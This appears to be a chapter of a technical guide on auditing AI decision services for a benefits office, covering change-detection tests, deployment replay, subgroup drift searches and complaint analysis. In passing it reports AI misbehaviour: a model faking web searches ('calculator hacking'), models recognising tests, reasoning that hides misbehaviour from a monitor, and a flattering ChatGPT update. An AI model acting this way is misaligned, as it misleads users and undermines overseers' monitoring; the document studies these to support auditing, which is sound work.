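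When Zhu and colleagues changed only the type of processor, the test raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, close to the intended 5%. It was good at detecting hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It was much worse at detecting compressed models, which providers may use to save money. Its power, averaged over shares of substituted answers from 0% to 100%, was 0.39 to 0.64 when the substitute stored its weights in 4 bits each. For two of the three 8-bit models, it was about 0.05, no better than chance.

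Honest providers may also run the same model at a different temperature, discourage repeated words or add standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit whose alarm threshold allows for 16 to 19 such configurations. With thresholds set this way, the rank-based test and model equality testing had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

The audit in *API-TAIL* measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.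 This gap is serious because an older release is an obvious substitute for a provider to use.

The benefits office's task is easier if it compares one service's current behavior with that service's past behavior. The office then doesn't have to decide which settings are legitimate, because any lasting change is worth knowing about.

### Comparing token probabilities

Some services return more than text. They also give *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed that a single letter of input is enough to detect a change from these figures. They send "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat the request several times. For each of the *m* tokens that appear in the lists, they calculate its average log probability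 in the earlier sample, *a*ᵢ, and in the recent one, *b*ᵢ. The test statistic is the average difference:

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

As with maximum mean discrepancy, shuffling the responses between the two samples shows how large *S* gets by chance. Batching and rounding affect both samples, so the shuffling accounts for that variation.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only one step of extra training. The test's average AUROC was 0.92, and hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing scored 0.67 and would cost $146.

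They also monitored 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Almost all involved models with published weights, which customers might have expected to stay fixed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

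None of the 37 was at any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints the researchers tracked. They tracked these in 2025, before Ristea and Mavroudis collected their fingerprints, and used a strict alarm threshold. Still, the result suggests that many fingerprint changes have little effect on what the model writes.

The method's main drawback is that few services return the figures it needs. Only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did.

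### Border inputs

B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only text. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more next tokens tie or almost tie for the highest score.

Suppose two words both score 5, and a tiny change to the model raises one of them to 5.01. At temperature 1, that word's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need about 300,000 answers to have a good chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of answers would be enough. But if one word had already led by a whole point, the model would choose it practically every time at this low temperature, before and after the change, so no realistic number of answers would reveal the change.

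Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how detectable a small change is with a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines the power of the best possible test. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero if a single token has the top score, but grows without limit if two or more tokens tie for it. In the case of a tie, this holds for almost every small change to the model's weights, except changes that move all the tied scores by the same amount.

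Limited precision makes some scores exactly equal, which in theory should almost never happen, and batching then affects which option is chosen. This variation makes other tests harder but helps to reveal border inputs. Some serving systems now offer software that removes the effect of batching. If more providers adopt it, border inputs will probably become harder to find at temperature zero. Auditors could raise the temperature slightly, although Chauvin and colleagues found that this makes the prompts less selective.

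The method has a preparation stage and a detection stage:

1. Send the service many prompts of a single token, three times each, at the lowest temperature it allows.
2. Keep five prompts that produced more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check three times out of four.
3. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each first token appears. This is the baseline.
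4. At every later check, send each prompt three times.
5. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new shares of each token, and halve the total. Average the five results.

If a prompt used to produce each of two words half the time and now produces only one of them, its distance is 0.5. If it now produces only a word that never appeared before, the distance is 1.

A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one sample and not in the other. With 50 baseline answers, it would practically never miss a collapse from two words to one. But an unchanged model would give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, causing a false alarm. Averaging over five prompts helps, because all five would repeat a word this way in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly checks would still produce about nine of these false alarms a year, so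 the benefits office should wait to see whether the change lasts.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on altered versions of nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters. With hourly checks, it reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, model equality testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models altered by a single step of extra training.

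The researchers found border inputs at 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). Two others hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see its first token.

A separate trial covered 53 endpoints, each checked once a day for 23 days. A change counted only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. Eight endpoints met this standard. A public changelog confirms one of the changes. On 29 January, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two more changes may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model.

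Nobody has confirmed the other five, and the trial can't show how many changes the method missed. The researchers also chose cheap endpoints, so the share that changed may be quite different among the services government offices buy.

### Interpreting alarms and silence

An alarm from any of these tests shows that something changed, but not that decisions got worse. At one endpoint in the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits up text. Switching to a better model would also trigger an alarm. The benefits office can run a cheap test every hour and, after an alarm, resend its stored claims to see whether the new version decides them differently.

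Tests that compare a service with its own past also can't show which model the baseline came from, a limitation that *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out for border inputs. They would therefore miss a reseller that supplied a cheaper model from the first day. *KBF* (2026) checks a model's identity using facts at the edge of what the genuine model knows. Of the 28 reseller endpoints it tested, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer.

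The absence of an alarm is evidence only about the route the test requests took. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI models, while OpenAI's own service doesn't apply the same filter. A test of one therefore wouldn't cover the other. The office should send its tests through the same provider, region and account as its claims.

Even on the right route, a small test can miss a fault that affects only some requests. Suppose 16% of requests go to a faulty model that always picks the first of two tied words. That word's share rises from 50% to 58%, which would take about 300 answers to detect reliably, or about four days at three answers an hour. One-word prompts also leave much of a version untested. If the service starts to cut off long documents, claimants will lose evidence, but the answer to "x" will stay the same.

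Such prompts are also easy to recognise, because no benefits claim consists of a single letter. A provider could store the expected answers, or send these requests to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think the resulting inconsistencies would risk exposing the provider, but an office that sends only one-word prompts wouldn't see them. Providers can also obstruct the tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that forbid or could discourage benchmarking, so the office's contract should explicitly permit testing.

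The rank-based test avoids conspicuous prompts by using ordinary conversations, but the office can't run it on a model whose weights are secret. The office could instead search its realistic probes for border inputs, which would be invented claims that the system sometimes approves and sometimes refuses at temperature zero. Each check would cost more because claims are long. Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs only among one-token prompts, so it isn't clear how sensitive such claims would be to a change in the model. But a shift in their approval rate would be directly relevant to the office's decisions, and the provider would find the test harder to recognise.

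## Keeping a baseline when versions change

Error rates, matched-pair results and alarm thresholds all describe the version that produced them. When the version changes, the benefits office has to decide how much of its old evidence still applies. It can freeze the version to avoid the question, run the old and new versions side by side on the same claims, or replay past claims through the new version before using it.

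### Freezing the version

Old evidence stays valid as long as nothing changes. The US Food and Drug Administration had historically approved only "locked" medical algorithms and reviewed each later update separately (Feng, Emerson and Simon, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, 2019).

An office can freeze a model completely only if it runs published weights on its own machines. If it rents the model, the serving software may change even when the office requests a dated version, and the provider will eventually retire the model. Changes in the law, such as a higher income limit, also require the office to edit the prompt, which creates a new version. Freezing also preserves every fault in the system. Freezing a version for a few months at a time makes sense, but the office still needs a way to move from one version to the next.

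### Running both versions on the same claims

For a few weeks, the office can send every claim to both versions and pass only one of the two drafts to an official. Suppose the two versions disagree on 800 of a month's 20,000 claims. Only the old version approves 450 of these, and only the new version approves the other 350. The new version therefore approves 100 fewer claims, which lowers the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is √800 claims, or about 0.14 percentage points, so the difference is about 3.5 standard errors.

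If the office instead compared the old version's approvals in June with the new version's in July, the standard error would rise to 0.49 points, because different people apply each month. The office would need 12 times as many claims to get the same precision.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this approach to check whether a more efficient way of running a model has made it less accurate. They apply a one-sided McNemar's test because they are looking only for losses. In one experiment, they stored some of Llama-3.1-8B's intermediate results at lower precision, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about once in 59,000 tests. They report that the method can detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

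Since the test uses only the disagreements, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to produce any. They cut one benchmark almost in half and kept most of the useful cases. The benefits office should be more careful, because an entirely new model could fail on claims that the old one handled reliably. The office could run fewer simple claims but still keep some.

The comparison doesn't show which version is more accurate, but people can find out by checking a sample of the 800 disagreements. They can skip the claims that both versions decide alike, because those add equally to both error rates. The office should also run the old version twice on the same claims to see how many decisions differ when the version hasn't changed.

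Running both versions roughly doubles the model bill and requires the provider to keep the old one available. It also requires waiting for claims to arrive, and the small district would produce only about eight disagreements a month.

### Deployment Simulation

Running both versions on stored claims avoids the wait for new ones. The small district handles 2,400 claims a year. If the two versions disagree on 4% of a year's claims, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, versus 4.9 points when comparing two single months.

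OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale. In June 2026 it published a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
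3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader and count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attachments.

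The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or producing disallowed sexual content. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them after the release, before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

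Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these in its safety reports. The second assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

| Comparison | Rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | All rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted the right direction | 12 of 13 (92%) | 20 of 27 |
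| Challenging prompts predicted the right direction | 7 of 13 (54%) | 16 of 27 |
| Simulation closer than challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 9 |
| Simulation closer than assuming no change, GPT-5.4 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 20 |

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five predictions. The simulation was right in all five, but five cases are too few to rule out chance. Three of them concerned extremist content. None of the models had produced any in response to the challenging prompts, so those prompts predicted no change in all three cases.

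Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by 1.5 times or more. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better on average than assuming no change. It is still useful because it can predict a rise, which assuming no change never does. But a company that sees a forecast rise can't easily tell whether the model or the simulation caused it.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Replay did better when this behaviour first appeared, in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their automatic search would have revealed it before the release.

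To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. They suspect the main cause was running the replays through different software from the live service. The benefits office should therefore replay claims with exactly the prompt, settings and serving software it plans to use.

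The scoring method also has to stay the same. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it had changed its simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. An office that stores the drafts themselves can avoid this problem by rescoring the old ones with the new method.

### Whether replayed cases look like tests

A replayed claim is a real claim, so it lacks most of the cues that give invented ones away. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

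| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the conversation a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how it is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

A replay is harder to make realistic when the model uses tools. An untested coding agent could do damage if it acted on live systems, so OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge was then shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

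Newer models may still recognize a test when it replays real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

A comparison between versions is fair only if the scoring works equally well on both. For example, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's answers and 73 of Sol's. That difference is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of a test. But the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. This could explain part of the fall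 in flags.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside auditors rarely have access to a provider's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their work with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

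In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outside auditor would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

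These results suggest that an auditor can use old public data to learn something about ordinary chat, but much less about a system that looks up wage records and works through a file. The benefits office's best material is its own stored claims, if privacy law allows it to keep them.

### What replay cannot show

Replaying stored claims tests a new version only on the kinds of case that have already arrived. If the legislature creates a new benefit for carers, no stored claim will involve it, so the office will have to write probes to see how the new version handles it.

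Rare faults can also go undetected. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If the benefits office replays a month's 20,000 claims and finds no example of a fault, that fault could still affect up to about three claims a month. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the risky cases and then correct for their larger share, but this would help only if somebody knew which cases were risky.

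The method also replaces only a single answer in the old records, which may not show how people would react to a new version. Suppose the old version refused a claim for lack of a payslip, while the new one asks for the payslip. The stored file doesn't show whether the claimant would have sent it. Advisers may also learn which wording works best with the new version, and officials may check its drafts less carefully if they are better written. In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating more turns of the conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments used chat conversations, so the result may not apply to claims.

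External records can also change before the new version is tested. If it looks up a June claimant's wages in September, it may retrieve figures that weren't available to the old version. The office has to restore the wage records, the date and the income limit as they stood in June, or it may mistake a change in the records for a change in the system.

So replay works best as a first check. If the new version passes, the office can run it alongside the old one on live claims before relying on it.

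### Small changes that add up

Whichever method the office uses, it has to choose an earlier version to compare the new one with. Comparing only with the most recent version can hide a gradual decline. Suppose the office updates its system every month, and each update lowers the approval rate by half a percentage point. The standard error of a comparison between two months is 0.49 points, so each monthly drop is only about one standard error. After 12 updates, the approval rate has fallen from 60% to 54%, and 1,200 fewer people are approved each month.

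An alarm set at two standard errors would probably go off about twice during the year, when chance variation added to the fall. Each time, the office would see a drop of only about one point, and it would make the next comparison against the lower figure. An alarm set at two points would almost never go off. If the office had kept its original baseline, the third update would already have been 1.5 points below it, or about three standard errors.

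If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, approved drugs can get steadily worse. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same process for a medical algorithm, with a margin of five percentage points. They tracked the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating between them. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

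Comparing each update only with the original version has a different weakness, because an update can lose most of the earlier gains and still pass. In another simulation, the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved, and this rule let performance swing widely. The benefits office should therefore require each new version's performance to be within the office's tolerance of every version it has approved.

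*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such safeguards control the error rate only if the cases keep coming from the same distribution. The office can meet this condition by testing every version on one fixed set of stored claims. It doesn't need to keep old versions running, because it can save their decisions on that set. But the set will go out of date as the rules and the claimants change. Before replacing it, the office should run the current version on both the old and new sets to link the two series of results.

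The office can also add up the monthly changes. If it runs each new version alongside the previous one for a month, as in the earlier example, it measures every half-point fall with a standard error of 0.14 points. The 12 falls total six points, with a standard error of about half a point.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A version can also change several times while the model stays the same. In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

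| Change | In effect | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug in a caching change repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle |
| New prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality on three models |

The changes affected different traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

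Anthropic deliberately cut the reasoning effort after its tests showed slightly worse results but much faster answers, and it told users about the change. It reversed the decision after users said they preferred the better results.

The caching change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier edits. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test did not catch the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

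The prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one bad result among many tests can be chance, but chance is less likely when two models show the same drop.

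Unlike the serving faults of 2025, these changes did not affect customers who called the models directly. A one-word test of the model service would have found nothing while Claude Code's users were getting worse answers. Similarly, in OpenAI's data, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues note that changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

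The benefits office's log should therefore identify the prompt, settings and serving software behind each decision, as well as the model. For example, an instruction to keep drafts short could remove the reasons a refused claimant needs for an appeal. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and plans to have more of its staff use the same build as customers.

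The caching bug also shows a gap in replay. Many claims wait days for a missing document, and a replay that runs each claim straight through would miss a fault that appears only when the system resumes work. Some replays should pause and resume where the original claim did.

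## Deviations confined to a few kinds of case

The caching bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A decision system can fail just as narrowly, for example only on claims from one district or with one employer's payslips, while it handles everything else correctly. Figures for all claims together are then a poor guide, because the few bad decisions barely change them.

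### How an average dilutes a local fault

Suppose the approval rate in the small district falls from 60% to 40%, so that 40 fewer people a month are approved. The district sends 1% of the benefits office's claims, so the overall rate falls by 1% of 20 points, or 0.2 points. The table shows how many claims a single test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| What the office tests | Claims needed | Time to collect them | Approvals lost by then |
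|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval rate | 470,000 from the whole office | 2 years | 940 |
| District's rate alone | 47 from the district | 1 week | 9 |
| District's rate, as one of 1,000 subgroups | 144 from the district | 3 weeks | 29 |
| District's rate, as one of a million subgroups | 237 from the district | 5 weeks | 47 |

Searching many subgroups requires relatively little extra data. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across 1,000 tests, the office has to run each test at the 0.005% significance level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard errors. This triples the number of claims needed, whereas looking for the fault in the overall rate, where it is diluted, multiplies the number by 10,000.

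The number of claims in the subgroup matters much more. If one employer's former staff send five claims a month, 144 claims take more than two years to arrive, whatever search method the office uses.

Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, demonstrated the dilution with simulated loan applications. In one run, they changed the correct answers for a subgroup that made up 2% of the applications. The model's accuracy there fell to zero, but its overall accuracy fell by only about two points. They then tried four standard drift detectors on subgroups of many sizes. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% or more of the data, and none was satisfactory much below that. The false alarm rate hardly changed with subgroup size, so an operator who judged the detectors by their false alarms would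 not have noticed that they were missing drift in small subgroups.

An overall figure can stay the same when changes in two subgroups cancel out. Dolin and colleagues therefore also propose testing whether the joint distribution of inputs, predictions and correct answers has changed, not just the average accuracy. This can reveal a decline in one subgroup, but they list identifying that subgroup as an open problem.

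### Searching for the affected subgroup

The simplest way to find such deviations is to list the subgroups in advance and test each one. If an office looks at the figures first and then tests only the district that looks worst, the result will mislead it, because one of 50 districts will usually look bad by chance. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolkit for comparing a model's performance across groups, treats this as a form of "hypothesizing after the results are known". The office can either correct for having compared all 50 districts or test the suspect district on next month's claims.

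DriftInspector, a method that Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, developed with two colleagues, automates the list. It works in three steps:

1. Find every combination of recorded facts, such as "woman, under 36, private sector", that covers at least 1% of the training data.
2. For each combination, compare the model's accuracy in a recent window with its accuracy in a reference window.
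3. Raise an alarm if any difference is more than five standard errors.

On a US census dataset with 14 attributes, this produced 192,099 overlapping subgroups. When the researchers corrupted the labels of one subgroup at a time, DriftInspector missed 15% of the changes and gave false alarms in 1.6% of the runs without a change. Among the detectors that tracked only overall accuracy and rarely gave false alarms, the best missed 25% of the changes. On a set of celebrity photographs, DriftInspector missed 2%, while that overall-accuracy detector missed 12%.

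The method can track any rate, so the office could use it to monitor approval rates without knowing which decisions were correct. But the small district would barely meet the 1% minimum, and its 60 complex claims a month, 0.3% of the total, would fall below it. An alarm may also point to the wrong combination. In one example with the photographs, the subgroup that the researchers had altered ranked 17th, behind many narrower subgroups within it. Somebody still has to work out what the highest-ranked subgroups have in common.

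When a subgroup can be any set of values, there are too many subgroups to list. Fifty districts alone can form more than a quadrillion sets. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) introduced *bias scan*, which searches the subgroups without listing them all. It was designed to compare a classifier's predicted probabilities with what later happened, but the office could use it to compare each claim's expected chance of approval with the decision.

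The scan gives each subgroup a score, which measures how much better the data fit if the odds of approval in that subgroup are *q* times the expected odds. In the district, approvals fell from 60% to 40%, so the odds went from 3:2 to 2:3 and *q* is 4/9. Because of a mathematical property of the score, the scan can sort the districts and consider a number of sets that grows only in proportion to the number of districts. It then holds the best set fixed and does the same for the next field, such as type of employment. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) explains that the scan repeats this until the score stops rising, and restarts from random points because it may have stopped at a local peak.

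The highest of so many scores will look high even if nothing is wrong. To allow for this, the office simulates decisions with no bias, runs the whole search on them, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the simulated searches produce a score as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A later version, in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), examines subgroups within a protected class. It estimates how often each subgroup's members would have been refused, given their other circumstances, if belonging to the class made no difference. It then searches for the subgroup whose actual refusal rate differs most from that estimate. It could find, for example, that the system disadvantages older women with irregular incomes but not older women in general.

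Like AITEST's coverage measure, these methods can't use a fact that nobody recorded, so the misread payslips could be scattered over many subgroups and make up only a small share of each. The office can easily add fields for the employer, the type of file and the language of each document, but it can't add one for a distinction it hasn't thought of.

### Choosing probes as the results come in

The office can write as many probe claims from a small district as it likes, so the number of real claims there is no longer a limit. If it sent 1,000 probes in proportion to its intake, only ten would come from the small district. *Stratified* probes, spread evenly over the 50 districts, would give each district 20, which is still fewer than the 47 needed to detect a 20-point fall.

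*Adaptive* probing puts more probes where the system has failed earlier ones. But an auditor who keeps searching until they find a failure can make almost any system look faulty. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this with the betting method described earlier. The auditor chooses a subgroup, bets that the system will do worse there than the target, and only then sees the result. If every sizeable subgroup meets the target, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold, however they choose subgroups.

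For example, suppose the target is 90% correct decisions and the auditor bets on 70%. Each wrong decision multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the system is right only 60% of the time in the chosen subgroup, the stake takes about 12 probes on average to grow from $1 to $20.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on science questions, with a simulated AI system that did worse at chemistry, especially at advanced levels. An auditor who knew where the fault lay could detect it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. An adaptive auditor who wasn't told the subjects needed more, but did much better than a stratified auditor, who sampled evenly from the known subjects and often passed the faulty system.

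They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned from the text of the queries alone to concentrate on the weak categories.

A pass is much harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any fault, and only as the testing budget grows without limit. Their experiments also counted a fault only if it affected at least 5% of cases. A system could therefore pass even if it decided every claim from the small district wrongly.

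Adaptive probes are also bad for estimating the overall error rate, because they concentrate on difficult cases. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how neural networks work internally, illustrates the trade-off. In one experiment, sampling that learned from earlier results found a failure after a median of 118 samples, compared with 201 for a fixed weighting. The adaptive method needed 3,800 samples to certify that failures were rare enough, while plain random sampling needed 1,217.

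This is another reason to keep separate sets of probes for finding faults and for estimating rates. An office that wants to combine them has to record each case's probability of being chosen, so that a betting test like Chugg and colleagues' can correct for the uneven sampling.

### Complaints as a detector

Claimants know things about their cases that the log doesn't record. Someone who writes "you've read my monthly pay as weekly pay" has identified the fault and perhaps the employer too. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research in which complaints about US nursing homes predicted the homes' results at later inspections.

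Complaints can also arrive quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that this fault was unusually easy to notice because it affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. Misread payslips from one employer won't spread on social media. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which automatically sorts social media posts about AI, notes that such a method can't detect a harm until the people affected choose to talk about it.

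Finding local faults requires collecting complaints and counting them by group. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs no record of the people who didn't complain. The test raises an alarm when a group's share of complaints is more than β times its share of the population.

Suppose the office wrongly refuses 2% of claims everywhere except the small district, where it wrongly refuses 22%. The office then makes 396 wrong refusals a month elsewhere and 44 in the district. If one in ten of these claimants complains, the district sends about 10% of the complaints but 1% of the claims. With β set to 2 and all 50 districts under test, a well-sized bet would raise an alarm after about 90 complaints, which would take roughly two months to arrive.

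The result depends on who complains. Let *b* be the most that a group's ratio of complaints to actual harm could exceed the average ratio. Then

relative risk of harm in the group ≥ β / *b*

If the district is over-represented tenfold among complaints, and its people are at most twice as likely to complain as others, their risk is at least five times the average. Under-reporting is more worrying. If people in the district were a tenth as likely to complain as people elsewhere, they would send about 1% of the complaints, which matches their share of claims, and the test would detect nothing. Claimants who don't know that a refusal can be wrong are probably the least likely to complain, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a group is doing well.

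Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US database open to patients and doctors. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, and β set to 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Studies identifying young men as the most affected group were published later. This comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis.

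Their second, harder example used applications to three large US mortgage lenders in 2019. The researchers simulated which refused applicants would complain, and searched 115 combinations of race, sex and age for groups in which lenders refused unusually many applicants with healthy finances. The table shows the average results of the betting test.

| Who complains most | β | Complaints before an alarm | True relative risk of the first group flagged |
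|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 |
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 1.8 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test flagged groups that really were at higher risk, even when most complaints came from people whose refusals were easier to justify. A quicker test with a weaker guarantee did worse. When β was 1.6 and complaints were misleading, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, which is hardly a disparity. Correcting for many groups again caused little delay. But when two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test finds the larger one first, so a disparity in a small district will still take longer to detect.

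### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

The faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in 2025 show how a local problem can escape a company that tests its models extensively. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models:

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fixed from 4 September |
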